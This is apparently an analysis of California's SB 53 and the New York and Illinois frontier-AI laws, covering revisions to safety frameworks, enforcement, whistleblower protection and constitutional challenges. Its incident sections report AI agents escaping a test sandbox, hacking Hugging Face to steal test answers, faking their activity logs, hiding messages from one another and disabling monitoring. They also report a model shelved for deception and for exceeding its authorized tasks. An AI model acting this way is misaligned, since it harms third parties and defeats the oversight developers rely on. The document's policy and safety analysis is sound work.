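Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several AI developers have rewritten their safety frameworks, loosening existing promises more often than tightening them. OpenAI has also shelved a model that failed the company's own tests. Nobody has shown that the law caused the rewrites or OpenAI's decision. In the year's best-known AI incident, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company, and a California official said the law did not require a report. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so all the evidence so far comes from California.

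### The frameworks on the eve of the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve developers that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's effects.

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under these criteria, a developer should first state how much risk it will accept, in both probability and severity. It should then set thresholds in pairs. For example, if a model can help a novice plan a biological attack, its safeguards must withstand a stated level of expert effort to bypass them. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause.

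No framework came close to this. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Several gaps were common:

- All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
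- For loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Scores are low partly because the field is young, but a company that had copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where some measures, such as appointing a risk officer, require no scientific breakthrough. The best available governance practices would have earned 75 percent, while the median company got 20 percent.

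Vague wording matters more now that SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company departing from its framework.

The scores have limits. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the risk management scheme the criteria are based on, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own ideal. The scores also reflect whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly.

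### How developers have revised their promises

A law that makes companies follow their own rules is weaker if they can loosen the rules without anyone noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study collected every public version it could find of the same twelve developers' frameworks, broke each one into individual commitments, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies.

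Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether readers would learn of the change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

Suppose a framework promised to test every model and now promises to test only major ones. If the company announces that it will no longer test smaller models, the change is announced. If it writes that it has "updated its testing commitments", the change is partially announced, because the reader knows where to look but not what happened. If it mentions only its new cybersecurity rules, the change is silent. The study reports two rates:

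- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64 percent (252 changes) and the lenient rate was 30 percent (118 changes). The two rates differ because, for roughly a third of the changes, the company named only the general subject and left readers to find the change themselves.

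These figures somewhat understate Anthropic's disclosure because the pooled rates leave out five other revisions for which it published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu treated those revisions as fully disclosed. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

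Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to about 48 percent. Zhu coded a change as a weakening if it tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75 percent figure only to 70 percent.

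Companies' accounts failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they have added.

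The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, has also warned that many are quietly walking back safety commitments, according to KQED. Zhu notes that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models in general, has also found transparency declining after an early improvement.

### Did revisions become clearer after January 2026?

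Three of the eight revisions with an account came before SB 53 took effect, and five came after. The table gives the rates for each period.

| Revision | Timing | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | After | 86 | 67% | 31% |
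| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | After | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | After | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | After | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | After | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The strict rate was 60 percent before the law and 67 percent after it. This increase does not mean that the law made disclosure worse, because the later group includes three companies missing from the earlier one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their rates moved in opposite directions. Zhu makes no causal claim, and eight revisions could not support one, but they make it unlikely that SB 53 quickly led to clear accounts of what had changed.

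The wording of the law may be one reason, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but lets it do so without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, which any word processor can produce, would meet most of this need.

xAI published no account at all of its four revisions. The last was in June 2026, when the law was in force, and made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If this is the framework that xAI uses to comply with SB 53, the company seems to have owed the public a justification. Zhu does not allege a violation, and a company can keep one framework for the law and another for its voluntary promises, as Anthropic does.

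The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model, made by one of the companies studied, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases, and further Claude models checked the results. No other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. In a sample of fifty items, two other models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is more secure, since both models' codes showed the same pattern in that sample.

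### A correct conclusion on weak evidence

A risk report can reach the right conclusion without giving good reasons for it. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

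METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do much damage, which will stop being true as models improve. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

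After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 does not require companies to give outside reviewers this extra access, and a company with more to hide would be less likely to offer it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the safeguards its products use to block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

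Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

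Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident to it and ruled out the first three (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration of or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | Limited financial harm and no known casualties | Almost certainly not |
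| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some evidence of deception; the increase in risk is open to dispute | Unclear |

A lawyer could dispute the second row. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but the harm this one did was far below the definition's threshold, so it is hard to see how a catastrophic risk has materialized.

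One of several conditions for the fourth category is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a record that the developer uses for oversight looks like deception, whether or not the agents intended to deceive.

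Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the behavior must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which implies a broader exception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether the models would escape or falsify their logs, so the exception probably does not apply.

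The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute does not specify what the risk must have increased from. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in ability raises the damage a model could do, and that this breach fell far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents carried out a real cyberattack without human direction while their developer failed to notice. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). One could reasonably argue that OpenAI owed a report once the evidence of faked logs emerged, but OpenAI could have argued the opposite in good faith.

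### What the state received

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about the logs. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

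OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test by July 21. If making that connection counts as discovery, the 15-day deadline fell no later than August 5. OpenAI may have filed a report voluntarily, but the reports are confidential, so the public can't check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

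A mandatory report would have revealed little anyway, because it only has to include basic facts and OpenAI's voluntary announcement already gave more. Arnold and Llerena list questions that neither the report nor the announcement would necessarily answer, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warnings.

Voluntary disclosure also had gaps. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access covering only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. So they could describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careful.

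The breach was not an isolated case. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. These are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions. The number became public through an investigation and a lawsuit, while SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few of these events, if any.

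One of OpenAI's later disclosures fits the definition better than the Hugging Face breach. In October, the company reported that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring during internal use (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The exception for evaluations would therefore be hard to invoke, but the state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the danger had materially increased.

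Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorized intrusions by their own models. This openness has some value, since developers have revealed embarrassing events that the law did not clearly require them to disclose. But each company decides what to include, and one that discloses a lot attracts more scrutiny than one that discloses little. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

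The incidents have persuaded even supporters of the law that it misses too much. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors write that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The monitoring rule that OpenAI proposed in August concerns conduct that could bypass another company's security, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach without proof of deception or injury, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, let the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

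### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said this was because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

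Supporters of disclosure want more decisions like this one, in which OpenAI gave up a planned release after the model failed the company's standards. SB 53 could have contributed if OpenAI's published framework ruled out releasing such a model. The company had also learned that outsiders compare its releases with its promises. In February, according to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this.

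But OpenAI had several other reasons. Its models had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been commercially and morally reckless. The company had already paused some internal work on a forthcoming Astra model in August until it could add stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. The European Commission had also gained the power to impose fines far larger than California's.

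Government pressure was also increasing in the same weeks. California's attorney general was investigating the breach and subpoenaed OpenAI over it and other incidents. The heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Any of these could have led to the decision even if SB 53 had not existed, though OpenAI might have made it without any of them.

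It is also unclear whether OpenAI's published framework included the standard that the model failed. If the standard was only an internal rule, SB 53 did not require the company to follow it.

### What evidence could show an effect

To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to find a change that the other pressures do not explain. The simplest approach would be to score the frameworks again using the 65 criteria from December 2025 and compare the subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover with those it does not mention. Suppose the median score rose from 18 to 30 percent on the required subjects, such as outside assessment, and from 18 to 24 percent on the others, such as the search for unknown dangers. General pressure on the industry should raise both scores, so the extra six points would be an estimate of the law's effect.

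European rules complicate this comparison, but they could also help. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to write down what level of risk they will accept, which SB 53 does not. If scores rose mainly on that subject and among companies that signed, the increase would be due to the EU code rather than SB 53.

Higher scores would still show only that companies had written better documents. To find out whether companies behaved differently, researchers could look at how long each developer tested its models, how often it delayed a release, and how often it skipped a promised test. The most useful period would be January to June 2026, when SB 53 was in force but the Hugging Face breach had not yet caused widespread alarm. Researchers could compare each company's tests for catastrophic risks with its tests for harms the law does not cover, such as bias. If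 only the tests for catastrophic risks became more thorough, the law would be a plausible cause, but so would rapid progress in hacking and biology.

Most of these data are inside the companies. Illinois's audits could reveal some of them from 2028, but auditors will not be able to observe how the companies behaved before any of the laws existed. Direct evidence of a company's reasons could be more informative than any score. If the lawsuit against OpenAI produced a memo showing that executives dropped a release because their framework forbade it and their lawyers had warned them about SB 53, it would be better evidence than the shelved model is now. If the memo showed that they had considered only customers and the Hugging Face breach, it would suggest that the law had made little difference.

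## How is a breach of each duty found, proved and punished?

A missing public report is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can see that a model is on sale without one. Proving that a report is false usually requires documents or witnesses from inside the company. Proving that a developer took too little care requires experts who can explain what a careful developer would have done. California, New York and Illinois leave most of this work to their attorneys general. By early December 2026, no publicly reported case had sought a penalty under any of the three laws. California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

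### Enforcers and penalties

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot fine anyone. The text in AGORA bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, but has no rule for counting them. If a company repeated one false claim in its framework, a transparency report and an interview, the attorney general could count three violations and the company would argue that there was one. The federal FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this argument by setting its maximum penalty per day.

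In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, registers large developers and receives their filings, while the attorney general sues over the more serious violations. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, or files a false one, can owe $1,000 a day after a hearing, according to National Law Review's guide to the RAISE Act. At that rate, a developer would have to file almost three years late to owe the maximum penalty for a first false statement about catastrophic risk. The state has opened its registration portal, but a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that don't register, The Paypers reports.

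| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
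| Source of technical expertise | Specialists in the attorney general's office | A state research center, working with DIGIT | Independent auditors |

The Illinois figures come from National Law Review's summary of SB 315.

All three states need people who can understand the evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The state has also opened a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its staff may well conclude that a framework is too weak, but the RAISE Act doesn't let the attorney general seek a penalty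 for that.

### From discovery to judgment

Suppose a large developer releases a model in California. The developer's framework promises that an outside team will test every model for biological-weapons knowledge before release. The table shows how four breaches might be found. The last is a breach only where the law imposes a duty of care.

| What the developer did | Who is likely to notice | Most useful evidence |
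|---|---|---|
| Published no transparency report | Anyone who visits its website | The website and the release date |
| Claimed that the outside team had tested this model, when it had tested an older one | An employee or the outside team | Test logs, contracts and emails |
| Skipped the outside test | An employee, or any reader if the developer admits it | The framework and the release records |
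| Ran a test too easy to detect the danger | A specialist with access to the test | Expert testimony and competitors' practices |

In the case of the missing report, the attorney general would have to show that the law covers the company and that the company released a new or substantially modified model. Revenue is often public, but the amount of computation used in training may not be. The company's best defense would probably be that the release was only a minor update.

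A missing incident report is much harder to detect, because these reports are confidential. The state would have to learn of the incident from someone else. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, so a company hacked by an AI agent could file a report, and officials could check whether the developer had filed one too. The attorney general would have to prove that the event met the statutory definition and that the developer had discovered it more than 15 days earlier. In New York, where the reporting period can begin with a reasonable belief, messages between worried engineers might be enough to show that it had begun. National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned relevant facts and who assessed them, and those records would be among the first things an investigator requested.

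A false report looks the same as a true one. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can check. In their example, nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, so consumers, workers or suppliers who know a company's claim is wrong may have to push for verification. Querying a model also doesn't reveal who tested it before release.

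Once the attorney general had shown that the statement was materially false or misleading, the company could invoke the good-faith exception. It would probably have to prove that the exception applied, because California courts generally place that burden on whoever relies on an exception. The exception might protect the company if its chief executive had repeated a plausible but mistaken summary from the testing team, but it would not if the chief executive had received an email with the correct dates.

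SB 53 has no good-faith exception for a company that breaks a promise in its framework. A company that skipped a promised outside test because it honestly misread the framework would still be in breach, though the mistake might reduce the penalty.

Under a duty of care, experts for both sides in the case over the inadequate test would need to dispute whether a better test existed, what it would have cost and whether it would have revealed the danger. Competitors' published frameworks would help to show what was normal and affordable. Numerical estimates of risk would be harder to use. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude an expert's speculative forecast of a small company's profits. An expert who put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent could face the same objection, because there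 are no past catastrophes to support the number. A regulator would do better to identify a specific precaution that the developer omitted.

SB 53 provides only for a penalty and does not mention court orders to publish a report, add a safeguard or withdraw a model. The attorney general could seek such an order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and therefore lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

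### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The clearest public dispute over a standard a company set for itself began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that reaching this category required special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

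*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

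A court would first have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the attorney general could ask for the same approach here. OpenAI could answer that a state should not punish a company without fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is weaker than usual because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out.

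The clarification could also be a problem for OpenAI if it added a new condition to the framework. That would arguably have changed the framework, and OpenAI would then have owed the public a revised version and a justification. OpenAI owed nothing further if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant.

Even if OpenAI won on the wording, the court would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Both sides would need expert witnesses. A self-set standard is easy to enforce only when its conditions are easy to check. A promise to run a named test for at least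 40 hours would have left much less to dispute than one that depends on "autonomy".

Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action had followed by early December.

### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

The Hugging Face breach led to a lawsuit much faster. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint's caption does not mention SB 53.

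The unfair competition claim is largely about false statements. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. To prove this, the state must compare those statements with OpenAI's internal records, much as it would under SB 53's ban on false statements.

The nuisance claim is closer to a duty of care. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. The complaint also uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, dating back almost a decade, to show that the company should have foreseen the danger. Harm has already occurred, which makes the case easier than one about a catastrophe that might happen. OpenAI's reply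 that other major labs face the same problem could help show that its practices were normal, but *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, limits that defense.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, and it offers no obvious way to force a company to change its testing. The nuisance and unfair competition laws let the state ask a court to order such a change, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The unfair competition penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far less than $1 million, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted 100,000 customers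 who saw a misleading assurance as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant.

The attorney general has had difficulty getting evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, they show how much an attorney general depends on a company's cooperation, or on a judge willing to compel it, when no inspector has a right to see the records.

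Other plaintiffs are also relying on general law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

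On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the companies' own statements, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. The nonprofits may struggle to show such a loss, though the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can sometimes rely on staff time spent responding to the conduct it is suing over.

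A private group might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law to stop a violation of SB 53. SB 53 reserves its civil penalty for the attorney general but doesn't expressly rule out a private request for a court order. It's unclear whether judges would allow such a request.

### What employees can safely report

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about false reports and skipped tests. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

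The gap is smaller than it first looks, because SB 53 preserves an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, that protects employees in general when they report violations. The difference depends on what an employee wants to report:

- An engineer on the product team learns that the company skipped a test its framework promised. This would violate SB 53, so the older law can protect her if she reports it to the authorities.
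- The same engineer believes that a model is extremely dangerous, but the company has kept every promise and told the truth. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher who reported this danger to the attorney general. The engineer is not a covered employee, and the older law may not protect her because the company has broken no rule.

The narrow definition therefore matters most for carelessness that the three state laws don't regulate. People who see a lawful but reckless release might never tell legislators or the public about it.

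SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague on the safety staff with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists. The researcher must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

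The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. Suppose the researcher reports a skipped test in May and the company fires her in June. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a court order while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

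Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and normally share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. Sharing them could help an enforcer, since executives who had received a written warning would find it hard to claim that a contrary public statement was made in good faith.

### Auditors, evaluators and federal subpoenas

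Illinois's annual audits are the main exception to this dependence on insiders. The attorney general will receive each auditor's full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. An auditor could find that a developer skipped a promised test even if no employee reported it. But an annual audit might not examine a careless release until many months afterward, and an auditor who sees only a sample of decisions could miss it.

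California has started to set up a profession of AI auditors, but it has not required frontier developers to use them. SB 813 will establish a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry should not "grade its own homework". These standards could make an audit more persuasive in court, but they matter for SB 53 only if someone commissions an audit.

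Some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluation groups the following month. These evaluators could discover a false statement long before a regulator would, but they depend on the company's permission, and each company can require some redactions. SB 53 protects employees, so it probably doesn't cover a METR researcher who reports a violation to the attorney general and loses access as a result.

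The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand evidence on its own initiative. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A false safety claim could therefore break federal law as well as SB 53, but an honest admission of weak safeguards would not be deceptive.

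The FTC's separate power over "unfair" practices is closer to a duty of care. It covers conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. In either kind of case, the usual result is an order to change the practice, with fines if the company later violates it. As of early December, the FTC had opened an investigation but had not accused either company of breaking the law.

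### Free-speech challenges to reporting duties

A reporting duty forces a company to speak, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can fairly easily require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. If a court decides that a law makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a controversial subject, the government usually needs a much stronger justification.

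In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court decided in 2014, and confirmed in 2015, that the conflict minerals rule could not require companies to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The judges thought that this forced a company to accept moral responsibility for a war. Companies still had to investigate their supply chains and file reports.

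*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the AI laws. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their views on contentious categories of speech. The state agreed in 2025 not to enforce the requirement.

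In November 2025, the same court blocked California's SB 261 while a challenge continued. That law requires companies to describe their financial risks from climate change and their response. The court did not block the state's SB 253, which requires companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The order gave no explanation, but an emissions figure is easier to defend as fact than a description of future risk.

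AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI argues the law is unconstitutional because it destroys trade secrets and compels speech. LawAI considers the case a preview of challenges to future AI transparency laws, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not sued and had already posted their summaries.

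The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact secrets from their public documents. The speech argument is more serious against the framework requirement than against the duty to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as a model's release date. In a framework, a developer must explain how it thinks about a danger that experts still dispute, as companies had to do under SB 261. California could reply that it lets the developer choose its own position and asks only about the physical dangers of the developer's own product, which is very different from asking a social media company what counts as hate speech. That reply seems fairly strong, but X Corp. shows that it might not be enough.

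The ban on false statements is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. A challenge could still succeed where the ban covers noncommercial speech, for example if the state punished an executive for a misleading answer in a debate about AI policy.

A duty to test a model or protect its weights regulates what a company does, so it mostly avoids these objections. Developers could still argue that a model's code or output is speech, and that banning the model's release is censorship. Courts have not settled how far that argument applies, but it would be stronger against a ban on release than against a requirement to improve data center security.

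SB 53 might limit the damage from a successful challenge, because it lets a court strike out one provision and keep the rest. If a court removed only the duty to publish, a developer might still have to write a framework and follow it. The attorney general could enforce the framework's promises after obtaining a copy, but a group like the Midas Project could no longer compare those promises with a new release.

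## How do compliance and the risk of lawsuits shape what developers write and do?

Disclosure laws give developers a reason to promise little in the documents that bind them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate legal framework and kept their better-known safety policies voluntary. The risk of lawsuits, however, gives developers a reason to document their safety work, because a company accused of negligence needs evidence that it looked for dangers and dealt with them. But plaintiffs can use the same evidence, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep frank findings out of writing.

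### What each duty makes a company build

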